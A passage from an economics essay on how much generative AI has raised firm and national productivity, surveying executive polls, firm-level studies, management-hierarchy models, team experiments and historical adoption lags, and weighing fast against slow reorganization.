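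One would expect this difference if reorganization matters. A clerk who saves half an hour a day with a chatbot still has a job to do, and the firm can employ fewer clerks only if it combines the time several of them save. But a firm that was already doing well could afford more training and tools, which would produce the same link with performance. Pressure to cut costs might also lead a firm both to invest in AI and to dismiss staff. Bonney and colleagues report correlations, and the link with job cuts depends on the very small share of firms that made any.

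### What executives and workers have noticed

In the survey mentioned earlier, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. Eighty-nine percent saw no effect on labor productivity, and more than 90 percent saw none on employment. The executives who used AI themselves were not heavy users, and average use across everyone surveyed was only 1.5 hours a week.

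Executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise output at their firms by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, for a productivity gain of 1.4 percent. About half of the expected gain would therefore come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about three quarters of a percentage point a year. Employees in the United States, by contrast, thought AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

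Senior executives know their own businesses but have no special ability to predict how AI will improve. Most also answered before they could have seen much of what the models of 2026 could do. Their reports on the past are limited too, because sales per employee change every year for many reasons, and an executive would find it very hard to notice a half-percent increase from AI.

The survey of finance chiefs by Baslandze and colleagues, which covered nearly 750 executives in its March 2026 version, helps explain why estimates of AI's effect vary. Executives who were asked directly how much AI had raised labor productivity gave an average answer of 1.8 percent for 2025. They were also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and the gain in revenue per worker calculated from those answers was smaller, at about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4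 percent elsewhere.

Baslandze and colleagues think the direct answers were higher because some benefits, such as better quality or work that customers had not yet paid for, had not yet reached revenue. Bottlenecks could have the same effect, as they seem to have had among the software developers on GitHub. The finance chiefs may also have overestimated the benefit, since people can notice that a report took less time to write and forget the time spent checking it.

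The findings of the two executive surveys are closer than they seem. If nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 5 percent, most executives would report no effect, but the average gain would be 0.5 percent. In the survey of finance chiefs, gains in revenue per worker were most closely associated with using AI to develop new products or reach customers, and less with using it to cut costs. The finance chiefs expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.

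AI spending was low at most firms. The median firm had 118 employees, and median planned spending for 2026 was $35,000. Among firms that had not invested, 42 percent thought the technology was too immature and 36 percent said their staff were not trained to use it. The first answer supports the view that the technology itself held firms back, and the second is closer to the reorganization explanation.

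In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Users said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time on average. But the chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and the margins of error ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

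Employers strongly influenced whether workers used chatbots. About 83 percent used them if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 percent if it did not. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces with different policies and found no effect on pay or hours. The records do not measure output, however, so workers could have produced more in the same hours. Encouragement is also a small organizational change, and the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than current AI agents.

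### Firms that employ AI specialists

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found a much clearer link between AI investment and productivity. They used 15 years of data on publicly traded American companies and measured each company's investment by the share of its workers with AI skills, from older machine learning to generative AI and AI agents. This measure does not depend on executives' opinions of AI, and it covers many years before the Census Bureau began asking about AI.

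Companies whose share of AI workers grew faster between 2018 and 2024 also had faster productivity growth, according to *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026). When a company's share grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points over the six years and its total factor productivity by an extra 7.5 points, or roughly one extra point a year. The researchers found no such link over the previous decade. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) had used a related measure to show that companies investing in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Those companies had therefore grown without becoming clearly more productive.

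A gain that appears only after years of investment is consistent with a productivity J-curve. But AI also improved greatly over those years, so the gain may have appeared late because the technology had only then become good enough to be useful.

Babina and colleagues therefore used job descriptions to identify jobs that build organization capital, for example by turning a company's own knowledge into lasting systems and processes. About 58 percent of AI jobs did so, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The share rose from about half of AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while it stayed at about a third of other jobs. The productivity gains came with the AI jobs that built organization capital. This is better evidence than the timing, because if better AI alone had raised productivity, the gains would be less likely to depend on what the AI workers were building.

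The evidence still does not confirm the simple form of complementarity, in which AI adds most at firms that are already well organized. Babina reports in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains were especially strong at companies that began with less organization capital, so AI may be substituting for it. European firms, by contrast, had gained more from computers if they already managed people well. Both results can be right because the researchers measured different things, and a company with few documented processes can still be good at promoting and moving its staff. AI may also help a company build the organization capital it lacks, in which case it would cause reorganization as well as benefit from it.

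### Weaknesses of the measure

Counting AI specialists misses companies that only buy AI. If a company gives every employee a chatbot subscription but hires no specialists, it appears to have invested nothing in AI. Most firms use AI this way, since hardly any adopters in the Census survey had hired people with AI skills. In a later version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues conclude that AI adoption "mostly involves renting intangible capital". Babina and colleagues' results apply to large companies that built their own AI and may not hold for a small firm with a few subscriptions.

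Most of the period from 2018 to 2024 also came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the gains must owe a good deal to older, non-generative systems, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud.

The share of AI workers may also be linked to productivity by simple arithmetic. If a company dismisses many workers but keeps its AI specialists, that share rises, and sales per worker may rise too, even if AI had nothing to do with the dismissals. Total factor productivity is less exposed to this problem because it accounts for all inputs.

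According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and pandemic shocks do not explain the results. Selection is harder to rule out, because a company that expects to do well can hire expensive specialists before its productivity starts to rise, and a check on earlier trends would not detect this.

Job descriptions record what a company wants people to do, not what they achieve. AI specialists often build internal systems, so a method for detecting such work will detect more of it in AI jobs. The difference between AI jobs that build organization capital and those that do not is more informative than the gap between 58 and 31 percent.

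Studies using other measures find different results for similar companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee among the large companies in that index from 2016 to 2025. Its data combine early years in which Babina and colleagues found no gain with later years in which they found one, which could hide a recent improvement. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists a study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 in which adoption raised labor productivity by about 4 percent, mostly in large firms. The gain there came from more capital per worker, whereas the finance chiefs' firms had added little capital. In a review of the research, Babina warns that measures of AI can lead to different conclusions because some cover AI that a company develops and others AI that it buys.

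### Companies that succeeded

Case studies can illustrate what building organization capital involves. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, describe 51 AI projects at 41 organizations. One was at an American logistics company that received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone. Seven employees worked full time matching the invoices to internal templates and entering the data. Before AI could take over, the company had to review its 750 templates, most of which were repetitive, and cut them to a few hundred. Its experts then checked thousands of the AI's results and explained the mistakes. The company's president followed the work every week.

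Pereira and colleagues write that the difference between good and bad outcomes was always the organization and never the AI model. Their study cannot establish this because, as they acknowledge, they chose only successful projects and relied mainly on interviews with the people in charge. Interviewees described earlier failures in 61 percent of the projects, but the sample leaves out companies that failed and gave up. The projects' effects on jobs were also unusual. Reducing headcount was the largest outcome in 45 percent of them, while only 2 percent of firms in the Census survey said that AI had reduced their employment.

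### National productivity in late 2026

If many firms had made large gains from AI, national productivity should have risen noticeably. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, even though AI use had grown steadily. It was also below the roughly 2.7 percent growth in 2025 that Brynjolfsson had taken as a sign that the gains were beginning. A single quarter is too short to refute him, and a J-curve could still be holding down the measured figure.

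National growth of 2.1 percent makes very large gains at firms that use AI unlikely. These firms employ about a third of American workers, by the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate. If all of them had raised output per hour by 10 percent in a year, roughly what North Carolina's cotton mills gained from electricity, they would have added more than 3 percentage points to national growth. Other sources of growth would have had to be negative for the total to be only 2.1 percent.

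Smaller gains could easily go undetected. If the same firms had gained 2 percent, AI would have added about 0.7 points. The slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004, when hardly any firms used AI, was about twice as large.

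## What a firm reorganized around AI looks like

Only about 3 percent of American firms had built new workflows for AI by early 2026, so economists have few reorganized firms to study. They can still use theory to predict how AI should change who makes decisions, how many layers of management a firm needs and how it divides work. The predictions depend on how much of AI's work must be checked and on whether AI works alone or only gives advice.

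### Passing hard problems up

The economist Luis Garicano published the standard model of such questions in 2000. Workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to a manager, who knows more. This arrangement, known as management by exception, keeps the most knowledgeable people away from routine work. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, express the limit on a manager's time as

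h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

Here z is the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and h is the share of the manager's time that each remaining problem takes. The span of control, n, is the number of workers the manager can serve.

Suppose each worker handles one case a day, and each case passed up takes a tenth of the manager's day. If workers solve half their cases, 20 workers pass up ten a day, which fills the manager's time. If AI lets workers solve 80 percent, one manager can serve 50 workers, because they also pass up ten cases a day.

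A wider span can also remove a layer of management. With a span of 20 at every level, a firm with 1,000 workers needs 50 managers, three senior managers and a chief executive. With a span of 50, it needs only 20 managers, who can all report directly to the chief executive.

Output per person rises much less than the span does. Before AI, 21 people complete 20 cases a day, or 0.95 each. With AI, 51 people complete 50 cases, or 0.98 each. The firm needs less than half as many managers per worker, but it had so few that output per person rises by only about 3 percent. The gain would be larger if AI also let workers handle two cases a day instead of one. But each worker would then pass twice as many hard cases to the manager, who could support only 25 workers.

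### How checking can reverse the effect

Garicano's model assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A worker with an AI tool may get a wrong answer that looks right, and so never ask for help. To catch such errors, the firm may have managers check the answers. Suppose each check takes 24 minutes, half as long as solving a hard case.

| | Minutes a day per worker on hard cases | Minutes a day per worker on checks | Workers per manager |
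|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 0 | 20 |
| AI, no checks | 9.6 | 0 | 50 |
| AI, manager checks half the workers' answers | 9.6 | 9.6 | 25 |
| AI, manager checks all the workers' answers | 9.6 | 19.2 | 17 |

If managers check everything, the firm needs more of them than before it had AI. The break-even in this example is 18 minutes per check. AI should therefore let each manager supervise more workers where checks are quick, as when software can test code automatically, but may mean each supervises fewer where someone has to read a long contract closely. Workers could do the checking themselves, but only if they know enough to spot the mistakes, and the firm may have given them AI because they lacked that knowledge.

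### Tools for knowing and tools for asking

A firm can teach people to solve more problems themselves, or let them ask someone who already knows. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) argues that information tools move decisions to lower levels by making knowledge easier to acquire, while communication tools move decisions up by making it easier to ask. In examples from the 2013 version of the paper, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace because it was so hard to consult their governments, but now they rarely make major decisions.

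Bloom and colleagues tested the argument on American and European manufacturers, combining interviews about who made which decisions with records of each firm's software. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP), an information tool that combines a company's data on orders, inventory, staff and finances. In plants with software for computer-aided design and manufacturing, workers had more control over their tasks and pace, and plant managers had more people reporting directly to them. Intranets, a communication tool, were associated with less autonomy for plant managers. The estimate for workers was also negative, but not distinguishable from zero.

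Good management would not explain why plant managers had more autonomy with one tool and less with another, though a well-run firm might have more of every tool and also delegate more. Bloom and colleagues also used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP seller is based, as an instrumental variable. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and the estimates again showed that ERP increased plant managers' autonomy. This test is less convincing if firms near Walldorf delegated more for some other reason.

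The effects were modest. ERP raised plant managers' autonomy by about 0.19 standard deviations and intranets lowered it by about the same amount, so a firm that installed both would have seen almost no net change in autonomy. A 60 percent increase in the use of computer-aided design and manufacturing would have widened the average span by only about 0.4 percent, far less than the jump from 20 to 50 in the example.

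Generative AI can help a plant manager judge an investment without calling headquarters, but it can also summarize reports from fifty plants so that headquarters can make the decision. The theory does not predict whether the decentralizing or the centralizing effect will be larger. A firm's managers may largely determine this by choosing who can use the AI and what company data it can access.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

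ERP and intranets still left people to do the work. Ide and Talamàs extend Garicano's model to AI that can do the work itself. In their model, people who know less do routine work, and those who know more become "solvers", who help with the hard problems. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource.

| Kind of AI | How firms use it with people | Who gains most |
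|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a routine worker | It does routine work, with help from the best solvers | The most knowledgeable people |
| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | It helps the least knowledgeable workers, and may also do routine work for the best solvers | People at both extremes |
| Can only advise | It helps the least knowledgeable workers | The least knowledgeable people |

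When AI works alone at the level of a routine worker, some workers move up to become solvers. Those who remain in routine work do worse, because the best solvers now spend their time on problems AI can't solve, leaving less knowledgeable solvers to help the workers. As anecdotal evidence, Ide and Talamàs cite research in which junior analysts at investment banks grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the juniors. When AI works alone at the level of a solver, the less capable solvers return to routine work.

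More capable AI agents also need less help. In the paper's numerical examples, each request for help takes half a solver's time. By the formula for spans, one person can then help about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5 percent of their problems on their own, or about 13 that solve 85 percent.

Total output in the model is higher when AI can work alone, because an AI that can only advise leaves some computing power idle. But AI agents in the model, like people, always know when they have failed. If the AI agents didn't, people would have to check their work, and the advantage of letting AI work alone would shrink or disappear. The result is a weak argument for giving AI more autonomy in work where mistakes are hard to notice.

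The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale. An AI solver therefore cannot help an AI worker, because both fail at the same problems, so no firm uses AI at both levels. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI know more than people about some things and less about others. Neither ranks above the other, and together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone. This seems closer to real work. An AI may know far more case law than a lawyer but much less about what the client wants, so it is not obvious which should make the final decision.

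### Individuals and teams at Procter & Gamble

If AI can supply knowledge that a worker lacks, a firm may need fewer teams that combine different kinds of expertise. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Procter & Gamble. In a one-day online workshop in mid-2024, professionals developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

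The version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* published in 2026 covers 791 participants. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

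On average, one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and pairs with AI did almost the same as individuals with AI. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were similarly balanced. Both results weaken the case for putting two specialists on every early product idea.

Pairs with AI produced the most outstanding proposals, but they used twice as many people per proposal as individuals with AI. If two people each worked alone with AI, the chance that at least one would produce a top-tenth proposal would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or about 15 percent, the same as for a pair with AI. The firm would also have a second proposal, although someone would have to recognize which was better.

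Choosing well may be harder with AI. In one study, each person or pair wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI. The ideas picked by participants with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. Participants may not have used AI to choose, so the result does not show that AI chooses badly. But a firm that uses AI to generate ideas should probably have other people help choose among them.

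The researchers decided who worked in pairs, so they observed changes in behavior and output, not in the company's structure. Most participants hardly knew each other, and they didn't have to coordinate for months or redo failed work. An established team might gain more from its second member.

### AI built on a company's own knowledge

A longer trial suggests that AI can make colleagues consult each other more. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* describes an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. A lottery decided who could use an AI assistant customized with the firm's own knowledge. After three months, employees with the assistant worked and shared knowledge with more colleagues than the control group did.

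Specialists became more central as sources of knowledge than generalists did, but generalists had the larger increase in projects completed. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, the specialists were technical support staff and the generalists were sales staff.

In Garicano's model, experts should get fewer questions when a tool can answer them, but here the experts' role in sharing knowledge grew. The researchers suggest that AI freed up time for collaboration and made people more valuable as sources of knowledge. If colleagues bring experts harder questions, or more of them, a firm could be making a mistake by cutting experts because AI now answers the routine questions. But the number of projects completed doesn't measure their quality, and more contact between colleagues takes time.

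The change recorded in this trial was also in behavior rather than structure. Employees formed new informal ties, but the researchers do not report any change in jobs, decision rights or reporting lines.

### Fewer advertisements for coordinators

*Skill Deprioritization*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, used job advertisements to track the skills that 1,820 listed American companies asked for in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compared companies in industries whose jobs overlapped heavily with what language models can do against companies in other industries.

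In the more exposed industries, job advertisements asking for skills in dividing up and scheduling tasks fell by 23 percent relative to less exposed industries. Those asking for skills in coordination fell by 21 percent, in monitoring staff by 23 percent and in handling operational problems by 19 percent. Advertisements asking for skills in assigning people to tasks, designing incentives or resolving conflicts showed no statistically significant change. Exposed firms also advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs, as one would expect if they planned for each manager to supervise more people.

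The study's explanation is that AI makes it easier to split up work, share information and track performance, while people still have to settle disputes and decide how to reward staff. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The estimated fall for conflict resolution was about 20 percent, as large as the fall for operational problems, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The speed of the decline also raises doubts, because advertisements for skills in dividing up tasks had already fallen by the full 23 percent in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized around it. Exposed industries may have cut hiring for other reasons, such as rising interest rates. But the declines in task division and coordination remained after the researchers accounted for each firm's total number of advertisements, and tests with false release dates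 9 and 12 months earlier found no effect.

Spans should also widen, according to the study, because AI should make the time a manager needs for each problem more predictable. When problems arrive at random, a few long ones can cause a queue. Suppose eight problems a day reach a manager, and each takes a tenth of a day on average. If their lengths vary as much as they do in the study's model, the standard queuing formula gives an average wait of 0.4 days. If every problem took exactly a tenth of a day, the average wait would be 0.2 days, and the manager could accept about 11 percent more problems before the wait returned to 0.4 days. Predictability therefore matters much less in this example than the share of problems that workers can solve themselves.

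The researchers describe their results as early signals of how firms expected AI to change the organization of work. They did not observe a change in structure. A company can stop advertising for coordinators while those it already employs keep working as before.

### Whether one structure is best

MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) describes a real change in structure at only one of the two organizations that Katherine Kellogg and two colleagues followed for two years. Both organizations, an academic medical center and a corporate law firm, gave staff a secure place to experiment with AI, trained them and encouraged them to build tools that the whole organization could use. The medical center ended up with 141 such tools and the law firm with three. More than 80 percent of the law firm's participating experts dropped out of the effort.

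The medical center had made AI work part of people's jobs and counted it in performance reviews and promotions. It also had shared standards for judging AI's output, a formal process for screening risks, and technical staff to help with important projects. At the law firm, many participants said AI work went unnoticed in reviews and pay. The researchers found no meaningful difference in the two organizations' access to technology or readiness for AI. But two cases cannot show which of the medical center's changes mattered, and a count of tools does not measure how useful they are.

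This evidence doesn't favor one structure for every firm. In the computer era, firms with self-managing teams and delegated decisions got more out of their computers. Delegation should also work well with AI where workers can recognize a bad answer or easily test for one. Software companies, whose engineers increasingly direct and review AI agents, can use automatic tests for part of the checking, so they have a better chance than most firms of running with few managers. A law firm whose partners must read everything that AI drafts might need more partners for each junior lawyer than before.

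The best-supported prediction is that firms will need fewer people to divide up and coordinate work, but the support comes from theory and job advertisements. Firms that cut those jobs also risk losing people who could later judge AI's work. *Skill Deprioritization* warns that expertise may erode when people rely on AI to break down tasks and monitor results, and that with fewer middle managers, a firm has fewer candidates for senior jobs and fewer chances to test them. An experiment lasting a day or three months would be too short to detect these losses.

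## How long reorganization takes, and whether AI shortens it

Even a firm that knew which structure suited AI would need time to reorganize. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, while British establishments taken over by American firms seem to have improved their use of computers within three years. The table compares the earlier cases with AI.

| Case | First use | Half of firms or capacity | Visible productivity gain | Main causes of delay |
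|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in American factories | 1880s | About 1919 | By 1920 near cheap hydropower, 1920s nationally | Expensive or unavailable power, then old plants |
| Machine spinning in France | Late 1700s | Unknown | Large from the machines themselves, then a further doubling from 1806 to 1840 | No known best layout, slow replacement of bad mills |
| Automatic switching at AT&T | 1919 (invented 1889) | 1930s | About a third fewer operators after a city converted | Poor early switches, links to the rest of the business, small exchanges |
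| Personal computers in America | 1977 | 1993 to 2003 (share of workers) | 1995 to 2004 | New work practices, high prices at first |
| Industrial AI in American manufacturing | Mostly after 2012 | Not by 2021 (23% of plants) | By 2017 in young firms, not by 2021 in the average firm | Cost, no suitable use, lapsed routines in old plants |
| Generative AI in America | 2022 (ChatGPT) | Not yet (25% of firms, 45% of workers) | Small in executives' estimates, unclear nationally | Few new workflows, immature early models |

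The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product, which for electricity they take to be the Niagara transmission line of 1896. By that count, electric motors took 23 years to supply half of factory power. Counting from 1882, when Edison began selling electricity, they took 37.

The two researchers count generative AI's spread from GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2019. Seven years later, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, only 25 percent used a computer at work, and the share did not reach 46 percent until 1993. The internet spread about as fast as AI has. But hardly anyone could have used GPT-2 for work, and measured from ChatGPT's release, AI took only three and a half years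 to reach 45 percent. Both researchers work at micro1, an AI company, though these figures come from government and academic surveys.

People often use a technology long before their employer reorganizes around it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that American households have adopted new technologies faster over time. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of homes, and telephones took about six. But a household can buy a microwave oven without changing much else, so the trend is weak evidence about firms.

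### Four causes of delay

Old buildings and machines account for much of the delay in American factories after about 1914. Most office work has no equivalent of the line shaft, but it does have old software and badly kept records. The logistics company had to clean up 750 templates before it could automate its repair invoices.

Firms also need to find out which arrangement works. This took French mill owners decades, and seems to have taken large American firms five to seven years with computers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, call this work co-invention and describe a study of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell only after several years, and mainly at larger hospitals and in cities with many health IT workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs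 six years after adoption.

If existing firms can't or won't reorganize, better organization spreads only as fast as new firms grow. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms that entered in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll employment by 1998, a gain of about 2 points a year. So if only new firms had organized themselves well around computers, they would have taken twenty years to employ two fifths of payroll workers.

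Finally, the technology may at first work too poorly, as AT&T's early switches did, or cost too much, as electricity did for most factories. This delay is probably shrinking fastest for AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to Codex, which OpenAI designed for programming but people now also use for other work. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. An AI system estimated those hours, and the figures don't measure whether Codex succeeded. Still, users probably wouldn't have kept sending larger tasks if the results had been useless.

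### Why speed matters

Suppose that a firm produces 30 percent more once it has reorganized around AI, and that reorganized firms' share of the economy, measured by what they produced before, rises from 5 to 50 percent. Total output then rises by

0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5 percent.

Ignoring compounding, AI adds about 0.45 percentage points a year to growth if this takes 30 years, and about 1.7 points if it takes eight. American productivity growth slowed by 1.5 points after 2004, so the eight-year gain would more than reverse that slowdown, while the 30-year gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

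The fast course also produces more total output, even though both courses end at the same level. If the gain builds up evenly, the extra output over the 30 years is about 3.5 times the economy's original annual output on the fast course and 2.0 times on the slow one.

Growth would probably start slowly either way, because a few reorganized firms can't raise a national average much. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), the gains from steam power came only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy.

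A faster transition may be harder on workers. In a model by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden, large improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, because firms can save labor sooner than they can find customers for more output. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2 percent, because new and growing businesses employ most of the freed labor as it becomes available. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference between them is large enough to take seriously.

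### The case for a slow course

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have since developed it in a newsletter. They expect transformative effects to take decades, according to the outline of their argument in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

They expect AI to keep improving. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four steps: developing a capable model, turning it into products, users learning to work with those products, and organizations and laws adapting. Each step has its own speed limit, and many of the limits lie outside the model, so a better model cannot remove them. They add that the parts of a workflow that AI can speed up are often not the bottleneck, because earlier software already made those parts faster.

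Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. But the two report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. So part of the barrier was the product's awkward design, which OpenAI fixed in a single release. Changing a firm's jobs or the law is unlikely to be as easy.

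In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that each hour of use saves 15 minutes. This calculation suits chatbots, which work only while someone is using them, much better than it suits agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the heaviest 1 percent of Codex users at OpenAI had agents running for a combined 71 hours or more a day, so the hours people spend using AI no longer limit how much work it can do.

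Agrawal and colleagues offer a different reason for delay in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). They treat AI as a tool for prediction and argue that better predictions make a firm's decisions vary more. Suppose a furniture maker has always produced 100 chairs a week, and its timber buyer and truck drivers plan for 100. An AI system then predicts demand for 60 chairs one week and 140 the next. The factory can follow the predictions only if the buyer and the drivers can adjust too, so using the tool requires changes in three departments. A modular firm, whose departments work independently, has less trouble with this. The furniture maker could become more modular by keeping spare timber and trucks, but it would have to pay for them.

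The record supports this argument for only some firms. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan's view that firms such as Google and Amazon benefited from AI early because they already had the data and could easily adapt their workflows. The online retailer that added AI to its search engine also gained at once without changing anyone's job. Current agents can also do more than predict. An agent might tell the timber buyer about next week's 140 chairs and book the extra trucks, which would reduce the coordination costs central to the 2021 model.

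### The case for a fast course

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the opposing view that the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to a technology that can speed up its own adoption. Several more specific arguments support this view.

One reason AI might shorten reorganization is that a firm can change its software and workflows without putting up a building. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this makes experiments with new ways of working much cheaper than they were for factory owners. They compared OpenAI's staff with outside users in June 2026.

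| | OpenAI staff | Users in other organizations | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of text produced with Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once that week | 89% | 33% | 36% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions or tools for repeated work | 96% | 30% | 26% |

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, so its staff changed how they worked in little more than a year, faster than any factory owner could have. But outside organizations could use Codex too, and most of their staff had changed much less. Only 17 percent of those who used either product had used Codex in the previous four weeks. OpenAI's staff know the technology unusually well, have no limits on their use of it and often share tips, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The comparison therefore supports both sides of the question of whether AI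 shortens reorganization, because firms are no longer held back by their buildings but are still held back by skills, permissions and habits.

An agent might also take over a job without any change to the firm's workflow, reading the same emails and using the same programs as the person who did it before. This would be much like putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been, which was quick but saved little. It would also require reliable agents, and OpenAI's own agents still failed at more than half of the longer research tasks in October 2026, though their success rate had doubled since March. If that rate keeps rising, agents could take over many jobs in the same chain of work, and the gains could be far larger than from replacing one worker at a time.

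AI might shorten reorganization because, unlike earlier technologies, it can help redesign the work. French mill owners had to learn from their neighbors or hire an English engineer, whereas an AI system could advise thousands of firms at once. The startup experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Founders in the control group could have asked their AI tools how to reorganize, yet they found fewer uses for AI than founders who studied other companies. The experiment took place in late 2025, and newer models may give better advice, but they will still lack examples that firms keep to themselves, as MacroMed did when it painted over its windows.

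Some firms may also have learned from their last reorganization. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had adapted to remote work were better placed to adopt generative AI.

New firms have no old routines to give up, and AI seems to be making them easier to start. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where AI could help most. But even if new firms' share of employment grew 20 percent faster than it did after 1978, it would take about 17 years to reach 42 percent. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because the additional firms tend to be small. Through early 2026, industries more exposed to AI had not gained more jobs at new workplaces than other industries. New firms can therefore shorten reorganization by a few years, but most of the change could happen within eight years only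 if existing firms reorganized too.

### What better models would not speed up

Suppose a bank needs six months to design a new lending process and another six months to get regulators to approve it. If agents cut the design work to two weeks, the bank still needs six and a half months, and it can't shorten the approval time by running more agents.

Medicine has similar limits. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most American doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and more doctors may now consult them. But a doctor who follows bad advice can still face a malpractice suit, so hospitals will probably want a person to check the AI's decisions even after it is accurate enough to work without one.

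Public institutions can be even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. In legal services, they expect much of the gain from AI to cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, the lawyers produce more but their clients are no better off.

Work in the physical world takes time to test as well as to build. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that companies must wait for products such as self-driving cars to fail in real conditions before they can improve them. The public may not want to be part of that test. Software firms avoid much of this delay because they can run thousands of automatic tests overnight. A factory can't test newly installed robots this way, and AI does little to shorten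 the time it takes to deliver and install them.

People inside the firm must also agree to the change. In the slides *Power and Prediction*, Goldfarb (2022) notes that AI separates prediction from the rest of a decision, which can change who has power over the decision. A sales manager whose authority rests on a feel for demand has good reason to resist a system that forecasts it better. In a conversation introduced by UX Magazine (2026), Goldfarb argues that such resistance is often a bigger barrier than the technology. An AI system that drafts a new set of jobs in minutes still can't make managers accept them. Even the American buyers of British workplaces, who could impose changes they had already made elsewhere, saw no clear benefit in the first year.

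### What each side expects in the next few years

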